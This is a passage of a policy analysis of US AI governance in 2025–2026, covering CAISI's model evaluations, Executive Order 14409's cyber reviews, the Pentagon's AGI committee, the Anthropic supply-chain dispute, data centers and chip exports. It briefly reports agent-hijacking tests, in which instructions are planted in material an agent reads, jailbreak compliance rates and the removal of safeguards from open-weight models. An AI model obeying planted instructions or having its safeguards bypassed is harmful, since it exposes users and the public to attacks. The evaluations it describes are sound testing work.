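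The center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for all AI in September 2026. The tasks on NIST's page of the same name are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI," and no new task concerns superintelligence.

### More models to test, little money to do it

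CAISI gained access to more companies' models under Trump. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

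Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need these because a model that refuses to help build a weapon might still be able to, and a thief or a clever user might get past the refusal. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities.

CAISI's budget and leadership were much weaker. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. The center still had no permanent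 director in November, and other staff had also left.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its evaluations. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would let politics or the industry's wishes influence the findings, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more money and attention.

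A government sure that AGI would arrive within three years would presumably spend more than $10 million a year on testing for it. Other agencies may spend more in secret, and people who understand frontier models are hard to hire at government salaries. Still, the budget counts against the hypothesis that the assumption of near-term AGI grew stronger. The new agreements suggest that officials at least wanted to know what the next models could do.

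### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking," in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

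Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI had also measured prices, downloads and how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. These measures matter more in a race for market share than in a race to AGI.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 tells more about the frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability from its results on many tasks, much as examiners can estimate both how good students are and how hard the questions were. In its statistical model, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

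*p* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converted the abilities into scores like those of chess players and got 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a gap of that size, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

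CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had picked its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers to those. On one of them, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent.

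In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In cyber skills it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. Its weights were open, so users could remove its safeguards. Even with the safeguards in place, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. Mythos Preview is an early version of the Anthropic model that led to Trump's 2026 order.

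| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
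| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high-school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

China's lag in months shows who is ahead but not how near AGI is, since China could stay eight months behind whether AGI was two years away or twenty. CAISI's ability scores are more useful for forecasting. CAISI plots them over time and fits a trend line, which officials could extend, as Buchanan had done with the trends he saw in the White House. This works only while the tests are hard enough. The mathematics test in the table no longer distinguishes a lagging model from one at the frontier, though the hacking tests still do.

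The published reports contain no test of whether a model can do AI research or copy itself to another computer. CAISI has published almost nothing about American models, so it may have tested them for these abilities privately.

### Mythos and the order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was very good at finding software flaws. Companies can repair such flaws, but criminals can use them to shut down hospitals or payment networks. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the model was one reason for an executive order on testing. An early draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump rejected the draft because he thought it would stifle innovation. Media reports said David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade him. Sacks dropped his opposition after the White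 House cut the review period to 30 days.

Sacks, who had written in 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong," now blamed the extra scrutiny on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about defending computers. It tells agencies to protect their own systems, hire more security specialists, and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

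1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on would qualify.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
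5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running power grids, banks and other critical systems can repair their software early.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. Trump added that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

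The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the commerce secretary only a consulting role, through NIST's director. But by October the Commerce Department was managing the reviews, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the agencies in charge could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury had expertise in threats to banks but not in AI generally. The institute also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed about whether a model was safe, which the order does not specify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes.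 It proposed that independent research centers already working for the Pentagon check the assessments. This would slow the process somewhat, but the government would still make the final decision.

### How the reviews worked in practice

On June 12, before the new process existed, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the version of Mythos meant for the public). Anthropic took both offline. The Brennan Center wrote that another company had apparently warned the department of a way around the models' limits on finding software flaws.

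On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 only to customers the administration had approved, and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default." The government approved the wider release on July 8. Curi's sources said that by October officials had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

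*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the reviews were "voluntary" in name only, because a company that had watched the government force a rival's models off the market would hesitate to refuse a request. The reviews do seem to have worked much like licensing in June and July, whatever the order said. What has happened since is harder to judge, because the White House finished its framework for the reviews around August 1 and did not publish it.

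In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the framework was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials presented it on August 4 to a group of companies, which agreed to it. According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework required secure storage and logs of who used a model during the review, but did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

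The framework leaves out open-weight models, so it doesn't cover the Chinese models that CAISI had been studying. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. That is reasonable, since a Chinese company would be very unlikely to volunteer for a review by the NSA. But the exclusion would also apply to American open-weight models.

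### Which trigger would notice AGI?

The 2023 order and Order 14409 use different tests to identify the models that officials most need to know about.

| | 2023 order | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations | Score on classified cyber tests |
| Who applies it | The developer, by counting operations | The NSA's director |
| When officials find out | While the company is planning or training the model | When the developer asks, or shortly before partners get the model |
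| Duty | Compulsory reports | None |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and the company's test results | Access to the model itself |
| Models a company keeps for its own use | Included | Only if the developer volunteers them |

Biden's threshold was based on the assumption that more computing power would bring new abilities that nobody could predict with certainty. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* gives compute thresholds as an example of misspecification, AI safety researchers' term for a stated goal that doesn't match what its designer wanted.

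Trump's threshold assumes that officials already know which ability to worry about and can measure it. Measuring the ability directly avoids relying on a proxy, and testers learn more from using a model than from reading a company's report about it. The order also assumes that models will keep improving, since it tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the tests. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, predicts new security concerns "as AI capabilities increase." But someone could believe all this and still think that AI would never do most office work.

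Suppose that in 2027 a company trained a model that could do most of its own researchers' jobs, and kept it in-house to help build the next one. Under the 2023 order, the company would have had to report the training run if it was large enough. Officials would then have known which model to examine, though not that it was close to AGI. Under Order 14409, the company would not have to report the model or give officials access to it, because the 30-day access applies only when a release is planned. CAISI might still hear of the model through its voluntary agreements, which have already covered some unreleased models.

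An AI that could replace AI researchers would almost certainly pass the NSA's threshold for cyber skills if anyone ran the tests, so the choice of cyber skills as a trigger is probably not the main problem. Such an AI would have to write software extremely well, and in CAISI's results the models that were best at attacking software were also much better than GLM-5.2 at writing it. The NSA would then know that the model was dangerous in the hands of hackers, but it would need other tests to learn whether the model could run a research project for a month without help.

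The 2023 trigger therefore seems better for early warning of AGI, while the 2026 reviews seem better for finding out what a particular model can do. A government could use both. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggested keeping the cyber tests secret but adding a public threshold based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether the government was reviewing them. Compulsory reporting above that threshold would restore much of what the government lost in January 2025.

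Models can also cause harm before release. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about such incidents, a gap that became obvious after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Safety policy under a new name?

There is a good case that Trump kept Biden's safety testing and mainly dropped the word "safety." The same center at NIST still tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, along with those of three more companies, and still checks whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. When Lutnick renamed the institute, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Order 14409 then made testing more prominent, with backing from the NSA. The Commerce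 Department's action against Anthropic was also far more forceful than anything Biden did to a model developer.

One counterargument is that these tests do not prepare anyone for AGI. The German technology site heise complained in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* that the order would harden computers against attack but contained no concrete measures to make AI itself safer. A model that did nothing related to hacking or weapons could still put millions of people out of work, or mislead the company that built it. Biden's officials had not solved these problems either, though they had asked for a broader set of tests.

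I find neither side wholly convincing.

The public lists of what CAISI and the NSA must measure fit a government worried about misuse of the next model better than one expecting AI to take over most intellectual work. The tests still partly help to prepare for AGI, because an AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would also be a very good hacker, and officials who have spent two years testing models will be better able to recognize such an AI.

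CAISI quietly kept testing models in 2025, after the change of government, on a modest scale and before any emergency. The order, the export controls and the reviews all came after Mythos, so they are evidence that officials reacted to a model they could see, not that they had expected it. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, thought officials had been caught unprepared. He told Politico, as PYMNTS reported, that because they had been dismissive of the risks, there had been "no preparatory work" and no hiring of the necessary experts, and that approvals now depended on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system." Khan is not a neutral source, and CAISI's 40 evaluations are more preparation than he acknowledged. But the administration did block Anthropic's models seven weeks before its own review process was due.

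## Military planning for more capable AI

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to plan for AI that did not exist yet. The act became law on December 18, 2025, less than six months before Trump's order on testing. One section mentions AGI four times, while the Action Plan never mentions it.

### The committee that Congress ordered

Section 1535 gave the secretary of defense until April 1, 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-in-command of each military service, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. Congress gave them these main tasks:

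- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI.
- Forecast, over several time horizons, the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as AI agents and new chip designs.
- Assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, how they might use it, and how to defend against it.
- Work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, and whether people could still override it.
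- Estimate the money, staff and infrastructure required.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

*S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), the Senate bill that preceded section 1535, defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and called the committee the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee." The final law dropped both the definition and the name, so the committee will have to decide for itself what counts as approaching AGI. *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (DefenseScoop, 2025) used a definition from IBM to explain the term to readers. Congress also made the committee's job broader than Rounds had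 proposed by adding a policy for any AI more advanced than today's, so an official who doesn't believe in AGI could still do most of the work in good faith.

It is unclear whether the committee has started work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that it existed or had met, and nothing public since seems to have changed that. They noted that the Pentagon did not have to announce either. They were more worried that the committee had no staff or budget of its own, that it might meet only three or four times before its report was due, and that its busy members might hand the work to subordinates. In March, Senator Jim Banks had tried to get the committee started with a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), Banks wrote that many experts expected AI soon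 to match or surpass people at various tasks, "including AI research and development itself." He wanted the committee to study China's security practices and how someone might sabotage frontier models.

The committee is weak evidence of what the administration believes, because Congress imposed it. Trump signed the act, but a president is unlikely to veto the annual defense bill over one section on a committee. Section 1535 does show that enough legislators took AGI seriously to make senior officers think about it. Hegseth's response would be better evidence of his own view. Announcing the committee and giving it staff would have suggested that he shared the concern. His public silence is slight evidence that he did not, although the committee could be working in secret.

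Some legislators wanted far more. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that the next year's defense act create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon. The initiative would run wargames about AGI, write crisis response plans, and assess whether the department should build AGI itself in a single, highly secure project. He also wanted minimum qualifications for the staff and a permanent team to track China's progress. If the department expected AGI within a few years, it might well do most of these things even if Congress didn't require them.

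### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out his own priorities on January 9, 2026, three weeks after the defense act became law, in an AI strategy that mentions neither AGI nor the new committee (Department of War, 2026). He directed the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" fighting force and predicted that AI would redefine military affairs "over the next decade." That timeline is compatible with expecting AGI by 2028, because Hegseth was describing how warfare would change, and armies might take ten years to reorganize around a technology that arrived in two.

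He ordered seven "pace-setting projects," each under a single leader who had to report progress every month and demonstrate results within six months:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve AI-based simulations |
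| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading AI models to three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Use AI agents in office work |

None of these requires AGI. Hegseth told the department to redesign its work as if "current AI technology" had existed when that work was first devised. A planner who expected much stronger systems soon might instead have asked, as Congress had just done, how the work would look with AI that did not exist yet.

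Yet he clearly expected AI to keep improving quickly. He wrote that frontier models were getting smarter every day and that the military could not rely on models "months or years old." He therefore made the ability to deliver the latest models within 30 days of public release a main condition of future purchases. This rule would have little value if AI progress were levelling off. It is perhaps the clearest sign of what the strategy's planning assumed, but it rests only on an expectation of steady, rapid improvement in products that companies sell. Like the reviews under Order 14409, it does not entitle officials to models that developers keep for internal use.

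In his best-known sentence, Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean that an AI pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and since the surrounding paragraph is about adoption rates and monthly reports, he may partly have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Basumallik and colleagues thought the strategy "seemingly prized speed above all else."

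If Hegseth did mean AI alignment, his judgment is easier to defend for the models of early 2026 than for AGI. When a model sorts images or drafts memos, a person can usually catch its mistakes. An AI that ran much of a military campaign could do far more damage before anyone noticed it was pursuing the wrong aim. The risk of imperfect alignment grows as models improve, but Hegseth did not say how capable they would have to become before the department should reconsider it. He may not have been thinking about AGI at all, but someone who believed that the first country to build it would dominate permanently might have written the same sentence and meant it more literally.

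The strategy also conflicts with the timetable in the defense act. Basumallik and colleagues explain that section 1533 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to use it on its major systems. By then, the Pentagon could have installed two years' worth of new models under the 30-day rule. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to speed, and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

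Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 was somewhat more cautious. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year afterwards because AI's abilities were "rapidly evolving." A yearly review makes sense if he expected the rules to go out of date, but a careful official would also order one for any fast-moving technology.

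In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The department said the office's mission had not changed. CAISI had also kept the same tasks when it was renamed.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy soon led to a conflict with Anthropic, one of the military's suppliers. Hegseth had ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days, so that companies could not forbid legal military uses of their models. The military had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous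 warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's account of what happened next. On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk," and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

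The government argues that commanders cannot depend on a tool if its maker keeps a say in how they use it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Anthropic was free to criticize the government or decline its business. But he thought the department faced real uncertainty if a "mission-critical" supplier reserved control over lawful military uses. That worry is reasonable for software that the supplier updates constantly.

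Anthropic answered that the government could have bought another model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, Anthropic's side argued that Hegseth had to try milder measures before using a label typically reserved for companies from adversary countries. The company also argued that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In its view, the appeals court's reading of the law gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). These objections are stronger against the label than against the decision to stop buying Claude, which the department could have carried out by ending its contracts.

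Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explained that there are two cases because Hegseth used two laws. In California, a federal judge blocked one designation in March and set it aside on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying its actions "slim." According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

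In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. It did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, so the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought at that time that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

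Hegseth evidently thought frontier models were too important for a private company to limit their use, but it is hard to tell whether he expected AGI. An official who expected it would find a company's veto over military AI intolerable, because the veto might soon cover the world's most powerful technology. But someone who saw AI as ordinary equipment would also object, since missile makers do not choose targets. And if the California court was right that the designation was retaliation, Hegseth could have made it whatever he expected of AI.

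Removing Claude fits slightly better with the view that AI is ordinary military equipment. If several companies sell similar models, as Sacks had argued in his "Goldilocks" post, the military loses little by dropping one. Dropping Anthropic would be a serious risk if AGI were two years away and the company might build it first. Hegseth might have accepted that risk to make other suppliers concede, so the removal is far from decisive evidence.

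Anthropic's two limits are also inconclusive evidence. Anthropic had told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" before Trump left office, and AI that could read and understand everything it collected would make mass surveillance much easier. But existing models could already help with surveillance, so a company with no view on AGI might have insisted on the same limits.

### Preparing for AGI or adopting today's AI

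Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that Washington was badly unprepared. He thought the country had "perhaps" 1,000 days left, which from the end of May 2025 means until early 2028. He distinguished the familiar race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race by all of humanity to ensure control of AGI before it arrived, and he thought that treating the two as the same invited catastrophe.

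Beall wanted the government to take three kinds of action, which he called protect, promote and prepare. Protection included tighter chip controls, security rules for AI companies, and alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It also included military plans in case another country raided American data centers or tried to assassinate AI researchers, because a country that feared permanent defeat might attack before its rival finished building AGI. To prepare, officials needed classified tests for loss of control, early warning of foreign AGI programs, a treaty with China, and plans for nationalizing AI development if it threatened the constitutional order. Beall compared the failure to imagine AGI with the failure to imagine the attacks of September 11, 2001.

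According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, thought the department had not used enough of the AI already available to it. He wanted to give AI tools to as many as three million users, because then "people start to learn how to use it" (DefenseScoop). A harsher version of the argument, summarized in Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, is that AGI is an undefined and perhaps unreachable goal that distracts the United States while China puts practical AI to use.

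Adopting AI prepares the military for stronger AI in some ways. A department with usable data, enough computing power, trained staff and systems that can switch models quickly could put AGI to work sooner than one that had spent three years on scenario planning. It would also know from experience where models fail. Beall agreed with much of this. Under his second heading, "Promote," he called for faster military adoption and the removal of bureaucratic barriers that Hegseth later attacked.

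They differ over whether adoption is enough. Giving three million people a chatbot does not prepare a general to decide how to respond if China seems to be months from AGI, or whether to disconnect an AI that half of his command depends on. It may make the second decision harder, since a military that relies more on AI has more to lose by switching it off. The argument that planning for AGI distracts from adoption would be stronger if the planning took much away from adoption. So far Congress has asked for a few meetings of senior officials and one report, with no new money.

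Some people with Pentagon experience share Beall's concern about control. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans would lose control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department or still did. The survey doesn't show how common this view is in a department of three million people, because those who worry about AI are probably more likely to answer it.

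## Data centers, science spending and chip exports as evidence of belief

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, a method called revealed preference. One can try to infer what a government believes in a similar way, from what it spends money on and what it gives up. The Pentagon can hold four committee meetings a year on AGI at almost no cost, so the meetings would be weak evidence of what anyone there expected. Decisions about data centers and chip exports may be better evidence, because they involve billions of dollars and could affect a rival's military strength.

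A policy is evidence of what a government believes only if the government would have chosen differently under another belief. Buying flood insurance suggests that a family fears a flood, but not if their bank required it for a loan. Data centers raise the same problem, since a president who thought AGI was fifty years away might still want as many as possible. A government's decisions are also harder to interpret than a family's because dozens of people can shape them, each for a different reason.

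### Stargate and two orders on data centers

On January 21, 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centers for OpenAI. They said they would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for the financing and OpenAI for operations. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, while Biden was president.

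At the Stargate announcement, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming very soon, and OpenAI's Sam Altman looked forward to building it in the United States. Trump talked about jobs and competition with China. He put no federal money into Stargate, though he promised to use emergency powers to help the companies get enough electricity. The announcement is decent evidence of what the investors hoped for, but weak evidence of Trump's own forecast. Few presidents, whatever they believed about AGI, would turn down the chance to present $500 billion of private investment on their first full day in office.

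A week earlier, Biden had signed Executive Order 14141, which was more specific about the purpose of new data centers. He told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three federal sites each for "frontier" data centers, where companies could develop models at or beyond the state of the art. Companies would lease the land, pay the full cost of construction and supply enough new clean power to match the data centers' electricity use. They would have to meet security standards and help the government evaluate the national security risks of models they developed there. Biden wanted construction to start by the beginning of 2026 and the sites to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

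That deadline fits Buchanan's forecast of extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could still have wanted the sites, but would have had less reason to hurry or to worry about who might steal the models.

The Trump administration kept the deadline at first. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites for data centers on its land and still aimed to have data centers operating by the end of 2027. In July it selected four of the sites.

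On July 23, Trump replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14318, whose text appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. A data center qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI. Power plants, chip factories and other suppliers can qualify if their sponsors commit at least $500 million. Trump offered them several kinds of support:

- The Commerce Department would start a program of financial aid, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.
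- Agencies had 10 days to list existing exemptions from environmental review that could speed up construction.
- Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger such a review.
- The Interior, Energy and Defense departments would offer federal land, including sites on military bases.

He named no sum for the financial aid and set no deadline for any data center to start running. The longest period in the order is the ten years of construction that officials would cover when they consulted wildlife agencies about endangered species.

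Trump's order differs from Biden's mainly in which data centers qualify. Its threshold is 100 megawatts, while Anthropic had told the White House that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, fifty times as much. The order also covers data centers that only run finished models for customers. Trump was supporting the AI industry as a whole, while Biden had singled out places to build the next generation of models. Trump also dropped Biden's conditions on security and model evaluation. These changes fit slightly better with a race for market share than with a belief that AGI was near. But the largest training sites easily pass the threshold too, and a government in a hurry to reach AGI might well remove every permit requirement it could.

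### The Genesis Mission

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. On November 24, 2025, Trump used the same comparison for a different project, the Genesis Mission. In the order launching it, he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025).

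The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science. The Energy Department, which runs 17 national laboratories, would combine the government's scientific data, supercomputers and robotic laboratories in a single system. The department would then train models on the data and build AI agents that could design experiments and test hypotheses. It had 120 days to catalog suitable datasets, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) reported. It had 270 days to try to show a first working version of the system on at least one problem.

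The order did not specify a sum. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced a first round of investments worth about $320 million, roughly a hundredth of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money (more than $30 billion, or about $2 billion at the time). Nobody else in America was building an atomic bomb in the 1940s, but in 2025 companies were already spending far more on AI than the government was. Energy Secretary Chris Wright acknowledged this private investment and said he wanted to turn some of the effort toward science and engineering, for which companies would need the laboratories' data (Reuters' *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*).

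Officials gave different impressions of how fast AI would change science. Kratsios said the Genesis Mission would cut the time needed for discoveries "from years to days or even hours." *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the White House aimed to expand the productivity of federal research "within a decade," and that the Energy Department's target was to double it. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7 percent a year, which would be remarkable for ordinary research policy but is a low target for someone who expects AI to do nearly all cognitive work by 2028.

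The target is defensible even if that forecast is right. AGI might think of a hundred new drugs in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to test them on patients, and a fusion plant takes years to build. The choice of fields is harder to reconcile with a race to AGI. The White House's priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy, space, quantum computing and chips, but not AI research. Someone who thought the first country to automate AI research would pull far ahead would presumably have made that research the top priority.

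The Genesis Mission therefore shows that the administration expected AI to become very useful to scientists, which is consistent with AGI arriving in either 2028 or 2050. The comparison with the Manhattan Project adds little evidence, since it concerned urgency and ambition, and the Genesis Mission involved much less money.

### Chip exports from January 2025 to November 2026

Export controls are more promising evidence because they require a sacrifice. Blocking chip sales reduces revenue for a country's own companies and annoys its trading partners, while allowing them may strengthen a rival.

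Biden's last major decision on chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, a few days before he left office. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Close allies could buy them fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China remained shut out. The rule also restricted the export of unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from the 2023 order. A government that saw chips as an ordinary export would be unlikely to give up sales to friendly countries such as India and Switzerland. The rule therefore suggests that Biden's officials thought the location of the world's computing power would soon matter a great deal.

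After protests from industry and allies, Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Days later, on a visit to Abu Dhabi, Trump announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus there using American chips. Sullivan had wanted the most advanced training runs to stay in the United States.

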